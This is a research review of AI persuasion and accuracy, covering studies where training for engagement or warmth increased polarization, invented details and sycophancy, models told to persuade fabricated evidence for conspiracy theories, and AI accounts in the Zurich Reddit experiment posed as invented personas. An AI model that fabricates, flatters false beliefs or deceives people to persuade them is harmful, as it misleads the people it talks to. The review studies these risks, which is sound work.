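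### Adding a second goal

Developers can train a model for approval and another goal together. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, looked for a way to make *New York Times* articles more engaging without making them more politically divisive. GPT-4o-mini rated 13,508 articles from 1 to 10 on engagement and polarization. Articles that scored a point higher for engagement also scored about a point higher for polarization, even after the researchers accounted for topic. When asked to make the articles more engaging, GPT-4o-mini raised their average engagement score from 7.7 to 9.0 and their average polarization score from 5.5 to 5.9.

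They then trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of rewritten articles with a method called direct preference optimization. It makes the preferred version in each pair more likely relative to the other, while keeping the model close to a reference version of itself. With two goals, the model π should maximize the average of

wₑ × rₑ(x, y) + wₚ × rₚ(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the original article and y the rewrite. The score rₑ rewards engagement, and rₚ rewards low polarization. The weights wₑ and wₚ add up to 1, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, scored the results:

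| Change from the original article (points) | Engagement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement alone | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Trained for both goals, equally weighted | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Both goals, with a less polarizing reference model | −0.05 | −0.78 |

The second goal removed more than half of the increase in polarization and about a sixth of the gain in engagement. This was partly because the model used less provocative language and gave a more balanced perspective, which affected polarization more than engagement. Changing the weights was less selective. The researchers estimated that raising the weight on polarization from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarization by about 0.6 points but engagement by 1.1. Human raters broadly confirmed the main results, though their engagement ratings don't show that more people would read or share the articles.

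Accuracy was not among the goals. The researchers read all 983 rewritten articles in their test set, found signs of invented content in about 30 (3%), and concluded that this was not a significant problem, though it might be for a newspaper. In one article, the model added a ten-year-old boy who was separated from his parents during protests in Hong Kong and reunited with them by strangers.

The model trained for engagement alone made a subtler error in an article about coronavirus tests. The newspaper had paraphrased a historian's opinion that President Trump was hurting his own credibility with voters. The model reworded the paraphrase and put it in quotation marks as the historian's own words. A claim-by-claim check might miss this error, because the historian did hold that opinion.

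A publisher could add an accuracy score to the same formula. Cheng and colleagues mention accuracy as a possible further goal but didn't test it.

### Training for a warm style

A model can also become less accurate when it is trained only to sound friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o itself, on the results. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting prompt, with instructions to "preserve all factual details" while adding empathy, reassurance and words like "we".

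The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training added an average of 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The damage also depended on what else the user said:

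| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The wrong-belief questions were phrased like "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Sycophancy audits usually test released models, whereas this experiment showed that a particular kind of training makes sycophancy worse.

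In control experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

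The most useful control was training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the warm replies contained the same facts as the originals, and the models learned more than a tone from them. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so the training data may contain some errors they missed. They suggest that people who write warmly often soften unwelcome truths, and that a model trained to be warm learns both habits. The rewriting prompt may have contributed, because it asked GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, and a model could extend that to validating their beliefs. That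 would help explain the errors about London, but not the extra mistakes on plain trivia questions.

### Telling a model to be accurate

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an instruction can protect accuracy when a model has been told to persuade. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Those experiments used GPT-4o:

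| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

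When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised people's belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. But arguing against a theory produced large changes more often than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward disbelief, while 7% moved that far toward belief.

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew the permission and told GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, but it remained about as good at debunking them.

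In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to. It often argued against the theory while presenting accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When it did promote the theory, belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% as much as with the standard model without the truth instruction. Based on these figures, weaker arguments account for a little more than half of the reduction in persuasiveness, and the conversations where GPT-4o didn't try account for the rest. However, the theories it was willing to promote may have been easier to defend.

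The researchers recruited the third sample separately, so they did not randomly assign the truth instruction. Participants in this sample were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. Still, the stable effect of debunking suggests that the samples were about equally open to persuasion. The researchers also didn't preregister the third experiment separately. Because they withdrew the permission to lie and demanded accuracy at the same time, the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

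GPT-4o could still mislead people with true claims, which Costello and colleagues compare to paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments.

The fourth experiment compared four leading models of early 2026, again with permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told the models to promote the theory:

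| Model | Tried to promote it | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, although nobody had told it to be truthful. Among the other three models, Claude raised belief the most and had about half the share of false claims. This fits the UK finding that falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

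In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, at least immediately, lowering belief by 19.2 points to below where it had started. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok had promoted the theory, and that increase was not quite statistically significant. The researchers used mock-up posts to avoid spreading conspiracy theories.

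### Why an instruction worked in one study and not in the other

El and Zou also told their models to stay faithful to the source, yet several kinds of misleading content increased. This is compatible with the GPT-4o result because an instruction affects how a finished model writes a particular text, while training for approval changes the model itself. GPT-4o could already distinguish many true claims from false ones, and nobody retrained it on the conversations that had persuaded people. El and Zou's prompts included the request for faithfulness throughout training, so whenever an unfaithful message won approval, the model learned to respond to that request with more messages like it.

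A simple calculation shows how far this selection can go. Suppose a share p of a model's posts contain an invented figure, and readers prefer such a post to a clean one with probability w. When they choose between two posts, the share of winning posts with an invented figure is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If readers have no preference, w is 0.5 and the share stays at p. With Qwen's starting rate of 1.66% and a w of 0.6, the share rises to 2.0%. Even if the invented figure won every time, the share would reach only 3.3%, but Qwen's rate after training was 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% with text feedback. The starting rate may have been low by chance. The repeat study's starting rate was 2.70%, which would allow a rise to 5.3%. If chance does not explain the gap, Qwen must have learned something broader than copying the winning inventions, such as a habit of using more figures, and deleting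 false posts from the training examples would not fully prevent the drift.

Other differences between the studies could matter. GPT-4o is a far more capable model than Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, and it was given a more forceful truth instruction. All of El and Zou's prompts asked for faithfulness, so the drift might have been worse without that request. A direct test would train a model for approval and compare the texts it writes when given no truth instruction, a mild one, and the strict one Costello and colleagues used.

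Training doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the UK experiments, models that imitated highly persuasive conversations became slightly more accurate, and training models to use a colder tone did little harm. The risk comes from rewarding approval when people prefer less accurate text. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. Training a model on those ratings would have rewarded the conversations that misled people. However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher overall ratings for debunking.

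Adding accuracy to the training objective would help only with errors that the accuracy measure can detect. A measure that penalized unsupported numbers would have caught the death toll in Quetta but not the invented boy in Hong Kong. A measure that checked every claim separately would catch the boy but miss the omission in the letter to Mill Street's shop owners, which didn't mention the loss of parking spaces. Catching that omission would take a comparison like the one Li and colleagues made between news previews and full articles.

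## Reach and influence outside the laboratory

The simulated readers in El and Zou's study had no choice about reading the messages, and neither did most of the people in persuasion experiments. A real campaign has to get someone's attention first. The number of people it wins over is roughly

people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage

If a council texts 10,000 residents about a bus lane, 2% reply, and its chatbot wins over 5% of those who reply, the council gains 10 supporters. It could gain another 10 by doubling either the reply rate or the chatbot's persuasiveness. Laboratory experiments usually measure only persuasiveness.

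### Words that spread

Most research on reach examines human-written posts. Brady and colleagues (2017) studied tweets about contentious political topics and counted words with both a moral and an emotional meaning. Each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, according to a later study, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. The usual explanation is that moral language signals which group the writer belongs to and emotional language gives readers a motive to share.

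In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) compared the explanation that moral-emotional words help tweets spread with a deliberately absurd one, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than counting those letters. Moral-emotional words may still help a tweet spread, but a correlation across a huge set of tweets is weak evidence that they do.

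Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that words about the political out-group were a stronger predictor of engagement. They counted words in 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. For a conservative account, an out-group word was the name of a Democratic politician or a label such as "leftist". They adjusted for the account's number of followers and for links and pictures.

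| One additional word | Change in shares or retweets |
|---|---|
| Political out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Political in-group | +5% (not significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The out-group figure was 99% for members of Congress and 41% for news outlets. One exception was the Facebook pages of conservative outlets, where in-group words did about as well as out-group words (37% and 35%).

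A writer can't expect to get 67% more shares by adding an opponent's name to a post. In one of the most popular posts in the data, a liberal outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached, and Facebook users shared it 82,886 times. "Trump" counts as an out-group word there, but many people probably shared the post because it was big news. Famous names can't explain the whole pattern, since general labels such as "right-wing" were associated with an even larger increase of 91% per word. Still, Rathje and colleagues call their results correlational, and they couldn't tell how much the platforms' ranking algorithms contributed.

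The language that attracts engagement also varies with the subject and the moment. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts in July 2024, when a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden ended his campaign. Hostility toward the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but immediately after these events, solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that in tweets about COVID-19 research papers, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no detectable difference.

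Better causal evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analyzed thousands of these tests and found that each additional negative word raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%. This is a relative increase, so a headline that would have drawn 200 clicks from 10,000 visitors would draw about 205. Randomization shows that the choice of headline affected clicks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of negative words, because editors chose the wording and headlines with more negative words may also have been more specific or intriguing.

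Clicks and shares are different outcomes, so the 2.3% doesn't refute the larger correlations, but it suggests that changing a few words in an otherwise fixed story brings a modest gain. None of these studies measured persuasion, and a Republican who shares a post mocking Democrats probably disliked them already.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested model-written persuasion on people who weren't being paid to read it. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, accounts run by the researchers commented on 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, describes three randomly assigned conditions:

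- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalized.** They also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community style.** A version of GPT-4o wrote the comment after training on earlier comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner before it went up, typically about 15 minutes after the draft was ready.

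| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The generic comments earned deltas at a higher rate than 96% of the forum's experts (active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas), and the personalized comments did so at a higher rate than 98%.

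The gap between the AI and human comments is less certain than it looks. The researchers randomized posts among the three kinds of AI comment but didn't randomize whether a person or a model replied. They also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. Even if none of the discarded posts had yielded a delta, the AI comments would have earned one on about 7% of posts, still more than twice the human rate.

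Personal data made little visible difference, as in the larger laboratory tests of tailoring. If the groups were equal in size, the interval for the gain from personalization runs from about −7 to +10 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain. The low score for community style is more surprising, because the model used for it had learned from comments that people rewarded. But the other two conditions used three different models, so the style may not have been the cause.

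Some of the comments also contained invented testimony. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a prompt on his blog that told the model not to lie about facts, but added that "you are allowed to make up a persona". *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, lists some of the results, including an account that posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers treat "this happened to me" as evidence, so these comments fail on factual fidelity even if every general claim in them was true. The abstract doesn't give separate success rates for comments with and without invented experiences.

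The forum's users had not agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team planned to tell users afterward. The moderators called the experiment wrong and said there was no need to experiment on people without their consent. The university at first defended the study, saying it provided important insights with minimal risks. The researchers then abandoned it, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

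The users in this experiment were neither paid nor told that researchers were watching, which removed one artificial feature of laboratory research. But people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and will read the replies, so the audience was already attentive and unusually open.

Their accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, or about six points for each of the 1,783 comments that The Decoder counted. The abstract gives no comparable figure for human commenters, but it reports that users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments.

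### Propaganda sites and influence operations

Language models have helped propagandists publish more, but there is much less evidence that the models have helped them find readers. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a website with ties to Russia that adopted OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of topics, and participants in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers gave participants the articles to read, so these results do not show whether the site reached more people.

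Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from countries including Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

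This is good evidence that those operations failed. It is weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because OpenAI can report only the ones it catches, and a clumsy operation is presumably easier to catch. An operation that runs an open model on its own computers wouldn't appear in OpenAI's records. The first report also dates from 2024, when the available models were much weaker.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

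In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used language models to hold text conversations with voters. A person usually writes the first message, and the model takes over if the voter answers, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, a company that sells this service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chatbot then replies within 30 seconds in any language.

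Campaigns load chatbots with approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains. The chatbots record what voters care about, and campaigns can use this information to shape later messages. Some chatbots also try to change voters' minds. Republicans have generally been quicker to adopt the technology, but Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used it despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI".

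The number of campaigns that did the same is hard to determine because clients prefer not to publicize it. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the chatbot in the first message. Competitors that rely on human texters object that a chatbot might give voters false information, or that a hostile voter might get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

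Most of the available results are about engagement. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Vector had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. That could fit the 5 to 10% response rate if each voter received several texts, or if many replies were too short to count as a conversation. Tadepalli cites a campaign with a response rate of 1.7%.

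A low response rate limits the total effect even if the chatbot is very persuasive. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and the conversation produces a lasting change of 5 percentage points among them. The campaign has persuaded 850 people, less than 0.1% of those it texted. This could decide a very close race, but it would be too small to detect in the election results.

Response rates can't show whether the texts persuaded even 850 people. Voters who talk to a candidate's chatbot for an hour may be supporters who enjoy the conversation or opponents who enjoy arguing with it. A campaign could test whether the texts persuade voters by withholding them from a random group, then surveying that group and the voters who received them.

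### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the cost of getting people's attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, they compared conversations with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet to videos by human advocates. In the first, the chatbot and a three-minute video by a teacher each raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

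This usefully complements the experiments in which newer models beat debaters and canvassers, because a campaign is more likely to be weighing a chatbot against a video than against a debater in a text chat.

The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants. For comparison, they used unskippable YouTube advertisements.

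| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chat through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives a cost range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest paid for people's attention, so cheaper models would hardly lower the cost.

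The comparison depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest for the video but assumed the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 points instead of 0.05, and the cost per person persuaded would fall from $100 to about $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530.

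Chen and colleagues describe this as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. The $48 to $75 estimate is therefore closer to a best case for chatbots than to a forecast, although people often quote it without the assumptions. It also includes any conversation in which the user wrote at least one message, whereas participants in the survey experiments typically wrote four. "Persuaded" means that a person came to support a policy, which may not change their vote.

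The researchers concluded that advertisements are easier to scale. A month on YouTube could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. Prolific has only about 110,000 active US users, of whom 5,500 could be persuaded. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an offer of $1 for a chat, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000.

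Meta's figure per million viewers is close to YouTube's (about 440 people against 500), so YouTube has little advantage in scale on these estimates alone. Its advantage becomes large only with a less pessimistic estimate of video's persuasive effect. At the median expert's estimate, the month on YouTube would persuade about 294,000 people.

### Missing effects or hidden ones

By late 2026, several writers were asking why such persuasive models had made so little visible difference. Tadepalli answers that experiments test persuasion in its easiest form. Participants volunteer their attention, read long, informative replies, trust the AI as a source and may not hold their views very strongly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading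 them.

According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This test could detect only a very large and very late effect. If an advertisement persuaded a voter in September, the October polls would already reflect the change, and the election result would not differ from the polls. Polls also miss for other reasons, such as misjudging who will vote, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction. AI-generated videos also reach people in the same way as any other video, so their failure to swing an election is weak evidence about conversations with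 language models.

Competition could also hide an effect. If both parties use equally persuasive chatbots, many voters could change their minds without changing the vote totals. Republicans use AI more heavily, so the effects are unlikely to cancel out completely in 2026. But even if only one side used AI, its messages would still compete for attention, since a voter may get five campaign texts in a day and see advertisements from both parties.

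Timing matters too. The effects of such conversations mostly fade within months, so one in spring might do little for a candidate in November.

Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen a bot account change anyone's mind, and cites hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. But someone persuaded by a convincing bot would probably remember it as a conversation with a person. The Reddit experiment ran for four months, apparently without its subjects noticing, and they awarded deltas to its comments throughout.

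Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional persuader. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI beat experts. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect on people who were already in a conversation, whereas Linch also counts winning attention, building relationships and influencing crowds. An AI could be more persuasive than a canvasser during a conversation but much worse at getting people to start one.

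Hackenburg and colleagues present the charity experiment as evidence of consequential real-world behavior. Linch replies that participants were giving away fractions of a pound, which may not predict what they would do with larger sums.

Linch also considers whether experiments might underestimate AI's persuasiveness, since ethics rules prevent researchers from using every tactic an unscrupulous persuader would. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones in the style of r/ChangeMyView, while the Zurich team's comments reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. But these percentiles aren't comparable, because the contractors rated argument quality, whereas the forum's users awarded deltas when a comment made them reconsider.

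The lack of a visible effect on election results is therefore weak evidence about what AI persuasion does in a conversation, but the low response rates are fairly strong evidence that few such conversations take place. That limits campaigns and propagandists, who have to find an audience, much more than it limits the developer of a popular assistant, whose users start the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots already had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If an assistant consistently favored one side when users asked about politics, that bias would reach them without any advertising, and an analyst looking at campaign spending or fake accounts would find no trace of it.

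## Whether assistants should vary content by audience

When a user asks an assistant for one letter to shop owners and another to bus passengers, the response depends on how the developer trained the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how they want their models to handle such requests. Both companies present these documents as goals that current models don't fully meet.

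### OpenAI's rule on political targeting

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to produce content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers can switch it off. The models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

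That is the version of October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes list no change to the political rule, though both updates included other small edits.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four requests:

| Request | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| A speech on why Candidate X is the best choice | Write it |
| A 41-year-old father of two, interested in AI policy and leaning toward Candidate X, asks the model to change his view | Give information relevant to his interests and general arguments for Candidate Y |
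| A letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, and offer a letter that isn't aimed at him |
| Posts that stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by stressing their economic anxieties | Refuse, and offer posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |

The father who describes himself and asks to be persuaded against Candidate X is the hardest case because he wants the persuasion himself. OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation, and also an answer that begins by telling him Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. It rules out the tailored answer because anyone could otherwise get targeted propaganda by posing as the target. A user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" without giving personal details gets a direct argument, so the father gets a less direct answer because he described himself.

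His answer allows the model to bring up AI policy because he cares about it, and issues that matter to parents because he has daughters, which is already emphasis framing by audience. It doesn't allow the model to turn those points into a case for Candidate Y, but the line is thin because a careful choice of "relevant information" could have much of the same effect.

OpenAI also uses "manipulate" more broadly than usual. For example, it rules out a request for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, though nothing in the request involves fear, weakness or falsehood. OpenAI describes the policy as a cautious restriction on messages for specific audiences, and hopes to narrow it. In politics, then, naming a demographic group as the audience seems to be enough for a request to count as manipulation. It is unclear whether the shop owners of Mill Street are such a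 group or just people with a stake in a council decision.

The rule matters more because OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its framework for assessing the risks of new models in April 2025. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. The public may be more comfortable with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely agreed with the Spec, though broad agreement with a long document is weak evidence of their views on any single rule.

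### Tone may follow the reader, but facts may not

For most other writing, OpenAI relies on defaults that users can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two kinds. A model may adjust its tone and style to cues in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. In ChatGPT, personalization can't override the truthfulness and objectivity defaults. If models behaved this way, a chatbot that remembered a resident's car could explain the bus lane with driving examples, but it couldn't change the figures.

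OpenAI applies the same idea to opinions in its passage on sycophancy. When a user states a view while asking a factual question, the model may empathize with the view, but the facts in its answer should stay the same. OpenAI also rules out white lies. Its example is a user who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may comfort him, but it may not assure him that she will.

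A separate passage forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own. Steering includes concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasizing viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. The rule covers only the assistant's own agenda, so a user who asks for a one-sided essay should get one, and a developer may set up a chatbot that argues against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that people who talk to such a chatbot may not know that the developer has changed its default. For ChatGPT, the company promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity.

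These defaults give less protection to the people who read a letter than to the user who requests it. OpenAI's rule against lying covers third parties, and it also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. A letter to shop owners that leaves out the 40 lost parking spaces seems to break it. But the rule is a default, so a council officer who writes "don't mention the parking" may have overridden it. OpenAI then relies on its usage policies, which restrict misleading others and prohibit political campaigning, including producing political messages at scale.

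### Anthropic's approach

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in its current form in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. The company makes exceptions where errors would be severe, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. OpenAI's concern about users posing as the target is of the second kind.

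Claude's constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people apply to each other. Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive, which rules out white lies and paltering (deliberately creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing). Claude may still choose what to emphasize and frame painful facts compassionately. For example, it could tell a grieving son that he acted on what he knew at the time, but not that an earlier visit to the doctor would have made no difference if it probably would have.

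These honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which are claims Claude presents as true in its own voice, so writing persuasive text at a user's request or arguing an assigned side doesn't count as lying. The exemption is sensible for a debate student, who knows the essay is one-sided, but shop owners who receive a council's letter don't know what the council asked for. Whether Claude should write that letter therefore depends on how it weighs possible harm to them, and that judgment is harder to predict than the results of OpenAI's rule.

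The constitution also includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

### How well models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies a deliberately low standard, that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when another copy of that model is the judge. It uses 46 statements from OpenAI's Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules that Google's researchers wrote for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. GPT-4.1 generated 20 test prompts for each statement, and the judge decided whether each answer complied.

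Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. OpenAI's models were better at presenting a range of political opinions.

Each company faced a different set of rules, and "be kind" is easier to satisfy than a detailed rule about refusals, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies by obedience. They also aren't failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that had produced a spread of good and bad answers. All 16 models they tested are now old.

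The judges could also be too literal. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger requires a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models as non-compliant when they gave CPR instructions, although CPR could have saved the person. A literal judge would have similar trouble with the father who wants his view changed, since the right answer depends on whether a sentence about his daughters is information or persuasion.

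OpenAI has since published its own test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers using a short, human-checked scoring guide for each prompt. Some of the improvement reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models.

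The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause, so it can't measure compliance with the political rule precisely. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests, while someone who wants targeted propaganda may disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their published rules and how they ensure this. For tailoring, the most useful report would give results for this specific rule, including attempts to get around it.

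### What European law restricts

The European Union's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, restricts targeting based on personal data. An advertiser may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to that use. It may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions, even with their consent. Political advertisements must also carry a label that identifies the sponsor and discloses any targeting. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

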